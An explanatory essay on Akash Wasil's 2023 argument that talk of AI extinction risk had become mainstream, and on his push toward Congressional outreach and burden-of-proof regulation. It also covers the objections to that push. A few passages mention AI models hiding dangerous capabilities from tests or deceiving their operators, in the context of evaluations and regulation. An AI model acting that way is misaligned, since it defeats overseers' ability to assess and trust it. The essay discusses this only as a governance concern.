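# Akash Wasil's 2023 argument that the Overton window on AI risk had widened

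## What Wasil's posts of spring 2023 recorded

The Overton window is the range of positions that people can voice in public debate without being dismissed as extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, who used the idea in the 1990s to explain why politicians mostly choose among policies that voters already find acceptable. People who worry about artificial intelligence use the term slightly differently, to discuss whether someone can openly tell a journalist, a senator or a parent that AI might kill everyone. In March 2023 Akash Wasil argued in a short forum post that saying so was less strange than his readers feared, and would probably keep getting less strange.

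Wasil was a PhD student in clinical psychology before he moved into AI safety "field-building", which means recruiting and training people for the field. That same March he began governance work at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. He had little background in policy. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a December 2023 dialogue by Orpheus and hath, he mentions little beyond writing for the *Harvard Political Review* and taking part in the university's Institute of Politics. (Orpheus is Wasil, whose account on the discussion site LessWrong was called "Akash" and is now "Orpheus16".) He was writing for the AI safety community, the people and organisations who work to prevent catastrophe from AI. Many of them have ties to LessWrong or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

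Members of that community had reasons to keep quiet. Their central concern is existential risk, or x-risk, which means the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of AI safety work, wrote on his blog Cold Takes in 2022 that many people have trouble taking misaligned AI seriously, and his own shorthand for the scenario was the Terminator films without the time travel. Anyone hoping to influence officials also risked losing credibility. Wasil later told hath that when he went to Washington that May, he did not know whether people would hear "extinction" and think of science fiction.

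### The post of 23 March

Wasil begins *The Overton Window widens* (2023) by describing people he sometimes talks to who are afraid to say that AI might overpower humanity, because they think the belief is weird and nobody will take them seriously. He asks how weird it really is, and answers with a list.

Wasil began with articles about AI risk in the *New York Times*, *TIME*, CNBC, NBC, CNN and Vox. Some of the journalists had interviewed AI safety researchers, some mentioned extinction and some called for regulation. Ezra Klein's column in the *Times* cited a 2022 survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of a 10% chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI and suffer extinction or something similarly permanent. Sigal Samuel argued in Vox for slowing AI down. Wasil next listed Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as "Famous People Who My Mom Has Heard Of", then quoted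 AI companies and their leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Anthropic admitted that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. The list ended with two poll results under "Miscellaneous". In Wasil's wording, 55% of the American public say AI could eventually pose an existential threat, and 55% favour a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines.

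Wasil says he is not claiming that things are in great shape, that the journalists, celebrities and executives have the problem under control, that all the coverage is of high quality, or that talking about AI risk never damages anyone's reputation. He suggests that readers who wonder how odd they will look remember that major newspapers have profiled some of their odd beliefs. At the end he offers a "somewhat more speculative interpretation", that short-term and long-term AI risks are becoming more mainstream, and that this will likely continue "whether we want it to or not".

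### What the list can support

The post claims that the Overton window is already wider than nervous people think, and that it is widening and will keep widening. The list supports the first claim rather well, since almost any respectable example counts as evidence for it, whatever its date. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI may end the human race and kept his reputation, which suggests that people can say this, or at least that famous physicists can.

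Showing that the window had moved is harder, because it requires a comparison with an earlier period. Wasil spent about an hour searching for mainstream articles on AI risk, and asked his Facebook friends and some Slack channels for more. He did not repeat the search for 2015 or 2019, and an hour's search might well have found such articles in earlier years too.

Some of the best-known statements Wasil cites were already years old. Hawking's warning, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, dates from the start of December 2014, and AFP (2014) carried the story on the 3rd. Wasil notes the year himself. The most quotable line in the post, Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which Altman posted on his personal blog in 2015.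 So do the other two Altman quotations that Wasil lists under that year. Altman wrote the piece before OpenAI existed, while he was president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, so it is a little misleading to introduce the line as something that "leaders of major AI labs" have said. Wasil's summary also replaces Altman's "superhuman machine intelligence" with "[AI]", which makes the claim broader than Altman's.

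The celebrities Wasil cites are no better evidence of a shift. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the same three, Hawking, Gates and Musk, on the dangers of superintelligence in his *Superintelligence FAQ*. Gates is an odd example in any case, because the 2023 essay that Wasil quotes calls runaway AI a possibility but says the problem is no more urgent than it was before the advances of the preceding few months.

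Otto, an early commenter on the post who had co-written one of the listed articles, was glad to see the message spreading. But he pointed out that Hawking, Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been speaking out for close to a decade, and that this had not been enough "to change common understanding". If so, a famous person can warn about AI publicly for years while everyone else still feels unable to do the same. That counts against the level claim too, because the people Wasil wanted to reassure were mostly not famous.

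Other items look new. By 2023 Altman was speaking as head of OpenAI when he wrote that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential", which is different from musing on a personal blog. Anthropic did not exist in 2015. All the articles except Hawking's were recent, and it is at least suggestive that several national outlets covered the same fear at about the same time. But the list contains less independent evidence than its length implies. Klein's column and an NBC interview that compares AI to an airplane half of whose engineers see a 10% chance of a fatal crash both rely on the same 2022 expert survey. The CNN piece, as Wasil notes, is about present-day harms such as racist and sexist output. Otto's article was written by an advocate. Its publication shows that an editor judged the view printable, which is real evidence about the window, but it doesn't show that journalists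 had come to share the worry.

The poll is the only evidence in Wasil's post that has a proper baseline, but Wasil left out the comparison with that baseline, which would have been the strongest item in the post. Both 55% figures come from Monmouth University (2023), which telephoned 805 US adults between 26 and 30 January and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. It found that 25% were very worried and 30% somewhat worried. Wasil's paraphrase does not quite match this question, because a person can think AI *could* pose such a threat without being worried. Monmouth University had asked 1,005 adults the same question in 2015 and found 16% very worried and 28% somewhat worried, or 44% in all. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) had summarised the new poll a month before Wasil, in nearly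 the same words, and included the phrase "up from 44% in 2015".

The eleven-point rise is probably more than noise. The 2023 sample has a margin of error of 5.7 points and the 2015 sample one of 3.1, before any adjustment for its design, so the margin on the difference is between six and eight points. The rise also stands out because other answers hardly moved. In both years about four in ten people expected AI to do more harm than good, and nearly three in four expected it to hurt jobs and the economy. But the rise is hard to interpret, because people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. If the news coverage on Wasil's list were driving the worry, one would expect some gap between the two groups.

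In April 2019, between the two other polls, the pollster Scott Rasmussen found that 57% of voters already considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race, according to Hot Air's *Poll* (2019). He asked a different question of a different population, so 44%, 57% and 55% can't be treated as a single trend. Still, his result makes it hard to attribute majority concern to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. There is no earlier figure to compare with the other 55%, the share who supported an FDA-style agency. That share included 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans.

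These polls are also an imperfect guide to the Overton window, because what people will tell a stranger on the phone can differ for a long time from what they can say in public under their own names. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a related point in a comment under the post. He said the public had been watching AI catastrophe for decades, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and an *Avengers* film, but had filed it under "just science fiction". In his view, the change was that billionaires and top scientists, whom journalists take seriously, were now voicing the idea.

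Most other commenters added evidence. One had heard entrepreneurs and investors discussing AI risk for the first time. Darren McKee, who was writing a book, had hoped to "throw a brick through the overton window" and found that the window had already moved. A few thought the widening was bad news. The most useful correction came from a LessWrong reader who added more examples, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, but who knew of no US policymaker who had discussed existential risk. The closest he could find were Representative Ted Lieu, who wanted a dedicated agency to regulate AI, and Senator Chris Murphy, who had tweeted that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry and, despite much mockery, maintained that the country was not ready. In late March 2023, then, Wasil's evidence covered newspapers, celebrities and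 companies, but not government.

### April and May

The post's forecast was soon tested. Within about a week, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks, had drawn wide coverage for an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest projects for six months. *TIME* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Readers collected these events in a LessWrong thread. *Widening Overton Window* also noted that several members of Congress had spoken about the risks of AI. Some readers doubted the opening would last. One recalled that public conversation about Covid had seemed hopeful in the spring of 2020, before it became political.

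Warnings about AI could also still draw ridicule. Asher (2023), in the *Independent* article *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means …*, reported that the White House press secretary laughed when Doocy, of Fox News, asked at a briefing about the warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Wasil could not have listed such a question at a White House briefing a week earlier, but the laugh was the reaction his nervous readers feared.

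In April Wasil posted the highlights of a much larger poll. YouGov (2023) had asked 20,810 US adults on 3 April how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, giving his headline figure of 46%. YouGov also found that 69% supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), while 13% opposed it. Wasil warned his readers about the wording of the pause question, which included the fact that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity" but did not include anything about the letter's critics.

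YouGov responded to such complaints by running a second poll from 7 to 11 April. It asked 1,000 adult citizens about extinction before mentioning any pause, let them answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI with eight other dangers. Concern was again 46%. YouGov also randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the pause question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original wording and 60% with arguments from both sides, so the slanted wording seems to have mattered less than one might have guessed.

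The list of nine dangers makes the 46% figure less impressive. AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. Much of the 46% may be concern that people express because a pollster asks about it. The age pattern also differs between pollsters. Monmouth found more worry among older respondents, while YouGov found 60% concern among adults under 30 and 30% among those 65 and over. Neither YouGov poll has an earlier reading to compare with, so both are evidence of the level of public concern but hardly of any change in it.

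Government was missing from the March list, but events in May began to fill that gap. Altman and other technology executives went to the White House early in the month, and on 16 May Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In his opening statement he suggested that the government might require licensing and testing for AI models above a certain level of capability. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, then read out the 2015 sentence that Wasil had included in his post. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules.

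The exchange that followed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* is the best single piece of evidence from that spring about what a wider window did and did not involve. A sentence about extinction could now enter the Senate record without anyone laughing, but a sympathetic senator could take it to be about unemployment. Blumenthal quoted the words about the continued existence of humanity, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. The original essay is about a machine that wipes people out while pursuing some other goal, not about jobs. Altman did not correct him. He talked about employment and described GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". The scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, later observed that Altman had still not named his worst fear, and Altman then spoke of the industry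 doing significant harm to the world.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Its wording leaves no room for the substitution that Blumenthal made. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed it, among them Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India, and from fields as varied as philosophy, law, climate science and pandemic research.

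Wasil had lacked this kind of evidence in March. His list combined remarks that different people had made in different years, for different purposes and with different degrees of alarm. Now the same people had signed one sentence on the same day. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and replied that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center also reported in its newsletter that the White House's attitude had changed since the press secretary's laugh, because the administration's new research and development plan for AI called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". The Center was right to notice the phrase, but the comparison probably exaggerates the change, because a research plan and a reaction at a press briefing come from different parts of an administration.

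A technology journalist also noticed the change, writing in a column that OODA Loop reposted that in six months the talk had gone from chatbots composing sea shanties to human extinction, and that "what was once an extreme view is now a mainstream talking point". The journalist added that AI doom tends to follow AI hype. The research group Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the CAIS statement and found majority support, but cautioned in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* that agreement may not translate into support for particular policies.

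Wasil helped draft the one-sentence statement. According to Orpheus, he did so before leaving for Washington, where he cited the statement in meetings with congressional staffers after its release. He came to think that this work had done more than a hundred times as much as many of his other projects. But when he first heard of the plan for another open letter, his reaction was "meh". By his own description, he was "all doomy" about it because the pause letter already existed. Only weeks earlier, he had told nervous readers that the Overton window was wider than it seemed.

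## His case for moving effort to policy and public communication

In the March post Wasil told nervous readers only that they could speak. Over the following year he also argued that more of them should, because the AI safety community was putting too many people into research and too few into talking to officials. He never set out the whole argument in one post, but pieced together from his posts, forum comments and the December 2023 dialogue, it goes roughly as follows. AI risk was now getting attention, but hardly anyone working on AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that might control AI) had ever spoken to a legislator. Legislators and their staff had no settled views on AI and wanted to learn, but this openness might not last, for instance if AI became a partisan issue. An additional person or hour of work would therefore do more good in outreach than in research.

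Wasil's claim was about where additional effort should go. He did not think research was useless, and he wrote that the best outreach often comes from people who know what needs to be done. His argument also assumes that officials who become interested in AI risk will then do something about it, which he discussed but never really established.

### A list of gaps

In March 2023, Wasil had not yet publicly ranked outreach above research. After a few weeks of one-to-one conversations with AI governance professionals, he posted a list of the areas they kept bringing up and the kinds of people each area lacked. The five areas were tests for dangerous AI models, rules based on computing power, information security, decisions about which research and models to publish, and communication about existential risk.

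The last area on Wasil's list was communication, which he included because several of the other governance ideas would require policymakers and industry leaders to understand the dangers. He wanted excellent communicators, people who had explained technical ideas to policymakers before, and people with good judgment about which ideas are worth spreading. He warned that every area had "downside risks" and that well-meaning people can easily do harm, and he advised newcomers to talk to professionals first and be wary of acting alone. He said his method was not rigorous and that the list probably gave too much weight to what he valued.

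### Proposals or political will

By early May Wasil was willing to take a side, prompted by Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023). Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted it on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Ngo wrote that people in governance overrate "analysis" and underrate "proposals". He listed about two dozen topics on which he wished there were a world expert, such as how to track advanced chips worldwide. He also advised readers not to worry too much about political feasibility, because all sorts of possibilities would open up later and somebody had to have proposals ready.

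A commenter, Peter S. Park, replied that the real constraint on governance was public support. Ngo disagreed. He thought the field was short of "good concrete proposals" and that any missing public support would come by default as companies released more powerful systems.

Wasil called this "a pretty big crux". He wanted more work on both, but at the margin he was more excited about raising awareness, winning political support and turning that support into policy. He thought few people were doing this work, and some governance professionals he trusted also gave it priority. He was also sympathetic to kinds of regulation that take a lot of political will. That sympathy probably matters most here, because getting companies to adopt voluntary tests takes far less public backing than creating a federal licensing agency.

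Ngo answered that he had not seen the proposals Wasil thought already existed. In his view, "Let's force labs to pass evals" did not count as a proposal until somebody had described the evals, which are tests of what a model can do. He added that advances in AI had produced a huge amount of political will "for free" that spring, and that the best the community had done with it was the call for a six-month pause, which he considered deeply flawed.

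Wasil then granted that both things were in short supply, and asked how concrete an idea has to be before anyone can build support for it. He promised three levels of concreteness and listed four:

1. **None.** People have a goal, such as not building AI that pursues the wrong ends, and no idea how to reach it.
2. **Low.** They have a goal and some vague means, such as tests, monitoring of computing power, or a domestic ban combined with a single international project.
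3. **Medium.** They want licences for models above some threshold, but are still working out whether to define it by the amount of computation or by cost.
4. **High.** They have picked the threshold and drafted the forms that companies would fill in.

His loosely held impression was that many laws and executive orders sit at level 2 or slightly above, and that regulators work out the rest. He therefore thought that an agency modelled on the FDA, or a treaty modelled on atomic energy regulation, was concrete enough to start with. He was confident that the US government would find a way to monitor computing power if it really wanted to. He also expected advocates to meet experienced policy drafters through outreach. As for the pause letter, he thought the community had lacked relationships with the relevant people as well as proposals.

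The two men disagreed less than this suggests. They differed over whether the details or the support should come first, and whether support would arrive without anyone working for it. Park thought some ideas on Ngo's own list, including global chip tracking, were probably infeasible until a great many people were alarmed, and he worried that a catastrophe might come before then. People are still having this argument. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later EA Forum post, states Wasil's side more bluntly than he did. It argues that good practices already exist but nobody enforces them, because awareness is low among the people who shape AI policy.

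### Who should have to show that a model is safe

Wasil had already called for a policy that would need a lot of political will. In *Reframing the burden of proof* (April 2023), he objected that some people who work on evals seemed to assume a company could release a model as long as independent testers found nothing wrong with it. He wanted developers to have to provide evidence that a model is safe, and a government or government-approved body to review that evidence.

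He gave his reasons most fully in the EA Forum copy, *Shifting the burden of proof*. He argued that losing humanity would be far worse than getting safe AI a few years or decades late. He added that tests might miss the danger, especially if a model had an incentive to hide it, and that AI companies have more money, expertise and access to their own models than any outside auditor. He compared AI companies to drug companies, which must run trials, report risks and wait for the FDA's approval before they sell a drug.

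Wasil did not put the chance of the US government adopting such a system above 50%. He thought it worth pursuing anyway, partly because "the Overton Window has widened a lot in a rather short period of time", an observation he had also made in his March post.

One reader told Wasil that if he wanted to ban AI development, he should say so. Wasil asked what his proposal had to do with a ban. The reader replied that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, so a rule requiring proof would forbid every system if taken literally. If applied loosely, the rule might lead to a six-thousand-page safety document that only large companies could afford to write, or to a proof of some narrow property, such as the model never outputting a racial slur.

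Another reader agreed with Wasil but preferred "burden of evidence" to "burden of proof". This reader expected a company to report that it had spent a certain amount trying to make the model misbehave and had found no problems. This standard keeps the proposal from being a ban, but it gives up much of what Wasil wanted. He did not want anyone to accept a search that finds nothing as a sign of safety, and having the company run the search hardly makes the result more convincing.

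Wasil admitted in a footnote that nobody yet knew concretely what evidence would be enough. He suggested that a nearly full understanding of how a model makes its decisions might be, and wrote that until companies could develop adequate tests "we should err on the side of caution". The idea was at level 2 or 3 on his own scale and still lacked the hard part, which is roughly what Ngo was complaining about. Wasil and his co-authors returned to the problem in *Affirmative safety* (2024), which draws on other high-risk industries, where the manufacturer already carries the burden of proof.

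Other readers argued about the comparison with medicines. One pointed out that the FDA has a record of keeping safe and effective drugs off the market, and suggested aviation as a better-regarded model. Another replied that AI regulators would face the FDA's dilemma, because people would blame them for excessive caution as well as for accidents, whereas hardly anyone complains that aeroplanes are too safe.

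### Fifty to seventy meetings

In May and June 2023 Wasil went to find out how policymakers would react to ideas such as licensing. He had been wondering about this while helping CAIS respond to a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to Orpheus and hath, he first consulted some 10 to 20 people in AI governance. The vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer, an aide who advises a member of Congress and drafts legislation. Most thought such talks important, neglected and confusing. Several encouraged him, but one "fairly prominent" person explicitly told him not to go. The trip was his own idea, and CAIS approved it.

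He sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy and got about 50 to 70 meetings. Most were with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. He doubted he could have got as many by writing about any other subject.

Wasil typically began meetings by introducing himself and CAIS. He said he was focusing on "global security risks from advanced AI" and described some of his ideas for the NTIA, then paused for questions. Staffers often asked about extinction, but also about deepfakes and how the country could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

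Wasil met very little of the disbelief he had feared. Some staffers told him they could easily see how AI might threaten global security, or that they were worried about something like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. But they rarely had any plan to act, and many were just glad somebody else was thinking about the problem. About 10% of offices said their member was very interested and was considering introducing a bill or taking a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance legislation. He thought most of the trip's value probably came from finding and getting to know these allies.

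Many staffers asked whether he had draft legislation, especially for the licensing system he was describing, but he had none. CAIS's response to the NTIA was more than 20 pages long, and he later wished he had written something much shorter and brought a bill.

These requests partly support Ngo. Wasil had said in May that a proposal for an FDA-like agency was concrete enough to begin building support. It did get him meetings, but the people he met wanted text. In the comments under the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, he wrote that by "concrete" he meant something close to the text of a bill, an executive order or a treaty, and that most public proposals had not become much more concrete. His example was a list of policy ideas by Luke Muehlhauser, a funder of AI governance work, which he called high-level. In May he had cited the same list to Ngo as a source of more specific proposals.

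Wasil thought people avoided this work because it is hard, because a bill leaves no room for the caveats common in academic papers, and because many researchers find it dull to decide which agency should do what. He also blamed gatekeeping. Bad bills can do real damage, but he suspected that the community's efforts to prevent them had discouraged intelligent people from writing good ones.

### What he concluded, and what a sceptic made of it

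Wasil came home thinking that the Overton window was "extremely wide". Congress had no ready-made positions ("cached takes") on AI, though he did not know how long this would last. He also thought it was very hard to get Congress to do anything. Most bills die at one of many stages, and with a Democratic Senate and a Republican House, any bill needed support from both parties. He still had some hope for AI, since few other subjects had led to international summits and entire executive orders.

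Wasil also argued that his own community should judge people by the policies they would support and advocate for, whereas caring about existential risk had once been enough to get a person into the "Cool Kids Club". He wanted people to publish their views, and to stop praising those who had taken no particular stance. He also thought outsiders imagined more secret manoeuvring in Washington than there was, and that for the most part nobody "has the ball".

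His main complaint was that the culture among AI safety people in Washington was too dismissive of newcomers and made what he called "high-directness advocacy" harder. By this he meant trying mainly to tell an audience what one believes rather than what it will receive well. He accepted that some people there would lose influence if they were fully direct, but he was surprised by how strong the pressure against directness was.

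Wasil's meetings provide limited evidence about how staffers respond to directness, because he was not very direct in them. He included loss of control over AI in a longer list of dangers and rarely made it his main point, which he later regretted. The trip is fair evidence that staffers would listen to a stranger from a safety nonprofit who talked about global security and openly used the word "extinction", but weaker evidence of how they would have reacted to someone who opened with superintelligent machines seizing power. The sample also leaves out everyone who did not answer his email.

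A commenter who had tried policy work in Washington in 2018, without much success by his own account, praised the dialogue but attacked its conclusions. He wrote that many staffers get their jobs because they are good at pretending to listen. Wasil had partly allowed for this. He had told hath that staffers are supposed to be kind and would never say that he had wasted their time. He relied more on what they did afterwards. Some introduced him to colleagues, some sent him drafts their offices were working on, and a few introduced him to members of Congress, two in total. Politeness does not easily explain these follow-ups, but Wasil said the most useful ones came from a minority of the meetings.

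The commenter's more damaging point was that Wasil had not mentioned committees or their chairs. The commenter estimated that 20% of members hold more than 80% of the power, and said that members in the bottom half are the easiest to meet because their offices exist to make visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important and described the process as he understood it. The leadership of each chamber refers a new bill to a committee, usually on the advice of a nonpartisan parliamentarian. The chair largely decides which bills the committee discusses, and many die there because no member champions them. It is hard to predict which committee will get an AI bill, since Congress has no AI committee, but he thought one could narrow the likely options to between one and three in each chamber. This explanation is useful to a beginner, but it doesn't answer the objection,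 because Wasil did not say how many of his meetings had been with the offices of chairs, or even of members who sat on those committees.

The commenter also thought the window was narrower than Wasil believed, because military-adjacent people in both the US and China were almost certainly pursuing AI for weapons, economic growth and information warfare. This argument extends "Overton window" from what a person can say in an office to what a government would agree to. The two hardly disagreed about what a person can say, since the commenter also saw unusual curiosity and open-mindedness.

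Another reader was astonished that most people in AI governance had never talked to congressional staffers, and asked what they did all day. Wasil replied that they mostly read and wrote papers. He said many had believed before GPT-4 that they would look crazy if they raised extinction with policymakers, though he was unsure how true that had ever been. Those who did engage with government had concentrated on the executive branch, which moves faster but often cannot create a new agency or licensing system without Congress. He came closest to summarizing his whole argument when he wrote that the community was still "probably overinvested in research".

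The disagreement with Ngo came up here too. One participant knew somebody who had been gaining influence in government but left for research because the AI governance community had almost nothing to ask the government for. Another thought that policy requests had appeared because ChatGPT and GPT-4 led officials to ask for suggestions, not because researchers had finished their groundwork. If so, attention came before proposals, as Wasil would expect, but, as Ngo had said, it came from the technology rather than from advocates.

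### Leaving the companies

In April 2024 Wasil wrote that it was a good time for employees of AI companies to "seriously consider quitting" and move into government or policy work. He did not want everyone to leave, but he hoped that everybody on the companies' governance teams, and many of their technical researchers, would spend at least two hours thinking or writing about their alternatives. He argued that people at the companies had already thought a lot about AGI, and that competition limited what they could change there. He thought governments still did not know what to do, and that an insider could explain specific dangers to national security officials.

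He also believed the companies distorted what the community was willing to say. Many people entering AI safety hoped to work at one of them, and knew they would lose the chance if they became known as critics. He found it easier to criticise the companies once he was spending more time in London and Washington than in the San Francisco Bay Area, though he suspected someone who moved in the other direction might have experienced the reverse.

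One reader agreed with the advice in principle but pointed out that governments hire slowly, so there was "no dishonor" in doing useful work at a company until an offer came with a start date. Another feared "evaporative cooling", in which the employees most worried about safety would leave and the companies would have almost nobody who took it seriously. Wasil agreed that this would be a problem if a very large share of them left, but he did not expect that. He thought companies would probably keep more safety-minded staff than was ideal whatever he wrote, because they pay better, move faster and carry more prestige than government. He saw a stronger case for staying at OpenAI, after a run of departures there, than at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

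## Objections to public advocacy and to the Overton window as a guide

Many people who objected to the turn towards advocacy were themselves worried about AI, but doubted that alarming more people sooner would help. Although few were responding to Wasil's March post, their objections are relevant to the case for outreach he later made.

### Crying wolf

In 2023 a writer on the EA Forum warned that the year's efforts to raise awareness "may have been too successful too soon". The writer thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away, but had noticed lay colleagues concluding from the news coverage that it was close. If it had still not arrived by 2028, the writer argued, people would have had several years of useful AI products, along with some ordinary harms, and the furore of 2023 would look as silly as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that many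 people remember as a failed prophecy of collapse. The dangerous period might be only just beginning, and politicians who had already staked some of their reputation on the issue would be hard to win back.

The writer did not think raising the alarm had been wrong. He or she advised saying openly that nobody knows the date, not gloating about winning a debate that the community might lose again within five years, and staying on good terms with AI ethics researchers, who would probably look right in the meantime.

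The best reply came from a commenter who argued that even if transformative AI is 20 or 30 years away, AI will be doing impressive things in 2033 and people will sense that more is coming, so hardly anyone will accuse the advocates of 2023 of crying wolf. The writer called this a strong counter-argument and thought it "plausible-to-likely". Another reader objected that impressive AI may not frighten people. Those who use it every day without harm may conclude that the doomers tried to slow down something wonderful.

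That last point seems right, and much of the warning still holds. The commenter's reply shows that people will keep thinking AI is important, but the writer worried that they might stop thinking it is dangerous. Still, the warning applies mainly to advocates who give or imply dates, and Wasil gives none in his March post.

### Regulation by default

Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) raised nearly the opposite worry, that governments would take AI risk seriously without much further prompting but would respond badly. Barnett, who worked at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, posted the essay on 1 November 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, and the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that day.

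Barnett thought many stories about AI risk depended on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He traced this assumption partly to Yudkowsky, who in 2011 had described the likely scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team builds a program that improves itself and takes over within weeks or hours. In that scenario, nobody would regulate the program because nobody would have noticed it. Barnett instead expected AI to spread through society over years, so that people would see each generation of models fail in public, become more afraid, and demand stricter rules. Governments had already held hearings and a summit even though AI had done little damage and had barely affected the economy. The timing suggested to him that new language models had caused this response, rather than any special push by effective altruists.

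He also gave a 60 to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, regulators might require developers to test a model in a simulation or to use a second model as a lie detector.

Barnett argued that if strong rules were coming anyway, the concern should be bad rules. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Congress passed it with bipartisan support to stop piracy, but it also banned bypassing digital locks even when the copying itself was legal, and some people think this discouraged cryptography research. He therefore preferred careful messages and expert-guided policymaking to "blanket public advocacy".

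If famous people and major newspapers are already talking about extinction, an extra hour spent getting them to talk about it is worth less. This objection applies to Wasil's programme as well as to the wider movement, and it draws on the same kind of fact as his March list.

Several replies questioned the word "anyway". Ulrik Horn suggested under Barnett's post that governments were moving partly because effective altruists had funded years of work on AI, citing a ranking of think tanks that put the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above Chatham House on AI. Siebe Rozendal gave the ranking little weight but agreed that this earlier work had made it easy for scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to read the arguments and go public. Barnett's timing argument doesn't really answer this objection, because a new technology can explain why officials started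 asking questions in 2023 while earlier advocacy explains some of the answers they found.

Barnett's forecast can't settle the matter either. A LessWrong reader of *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* pointed out that the forecast is for a world where people worried about extinction will almost certainly intervene, so even if it proved correct, it would be little evidence of what would happen if they didn't. Barnett mostly agreed, but thought a precise prediction was still better than the vague ones he usually saw.

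Other readers doubted that attention would lead to useful rules. Harrison Durland asked how often political talk on this scale leads to action, and feared that governments would weaken the action or redirect it to lesser risks. A LessWrong commenter found the summit's declaration vague and thought it barely mentioned control of AI. Another cited tobacco and asbestos, whose makers delayed effective regulation for decades although their dangers were much easier to understand than AI's. But Sammy Martin noted that Britain's new AI Safety Institute was already planning tests for models that deceive their operators, before anyone had seen a clear case of the kind of deception that worried Barnett's readers most. This is decent evidence for Barnett's claim that governments look ahead, although planning tests is a much weaker step than requiring companies to pass them.

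### The ratchet and the poisoned well

In 2024 a grantmaker in AI governance argued that the AI safety policy community had relied too much on the Overton window and neglected other models of political change. One was the ratchet effect, in which a modest policy is hard to reverse and makes the next step smaller. Another was "poisoning the well", in which a radical proposal makes its supporters, and everything else they ask for, look unreasonable. The Overton window allows for this, since an argument can narrow the window, but the grantmaker thought the metaphor hides the possibility because trying to open a real window doesn't usually close it.

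The grantmaker's example of a ratchet was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order. Companies had to give the government information about their most advanced models, a small demand compared with requiring a licence. But to collect the reports, the government needed an office, legal authority, and staff who could understand them. Anyone who later wanted stricter rules could ask Congress or the president to expand that office instead of creating a new one.

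The example of a poisoned well was Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay, which said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. The grantmaker regularly heard people in policy circles mention "bombing datacenters". Sometimes this seemed to make a milder idea look sensible by comparison, as Overton window theory predicts. At other times people cited it as proof that the doomers want crazy things or don't understand politics. A busy official who has heard nothing else about AI safety may reject a reporting rule because of who is asking for it.

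A commenter with long experience in Washington replied that Congress now passes few bills, and that most of those are either very large reforms or huge packages that have to pass. The commenter couldn't think of anyone effective who routinely asked for little. But by the commenter's own account, many small proposals become law inside those packages, which gives some support to asking for little.

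Wasil joined this exchange and agreed with much of the criticism. He thought the Overton window led people to focus on how radical a request is, when they should ask who their audience is and what it would find helpful. But he rejected the idea that radical beliefs are what damages relations with policymakers. He had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety world what annoyed them in meetings, and none had complained about ideas being too radical. He thought visitors did damage by being uninformed or rude, wasting people's time, or having no specific request. He also thought the best-known attempts to shift opinion, including the *TIME* essay, had been strongly positive.

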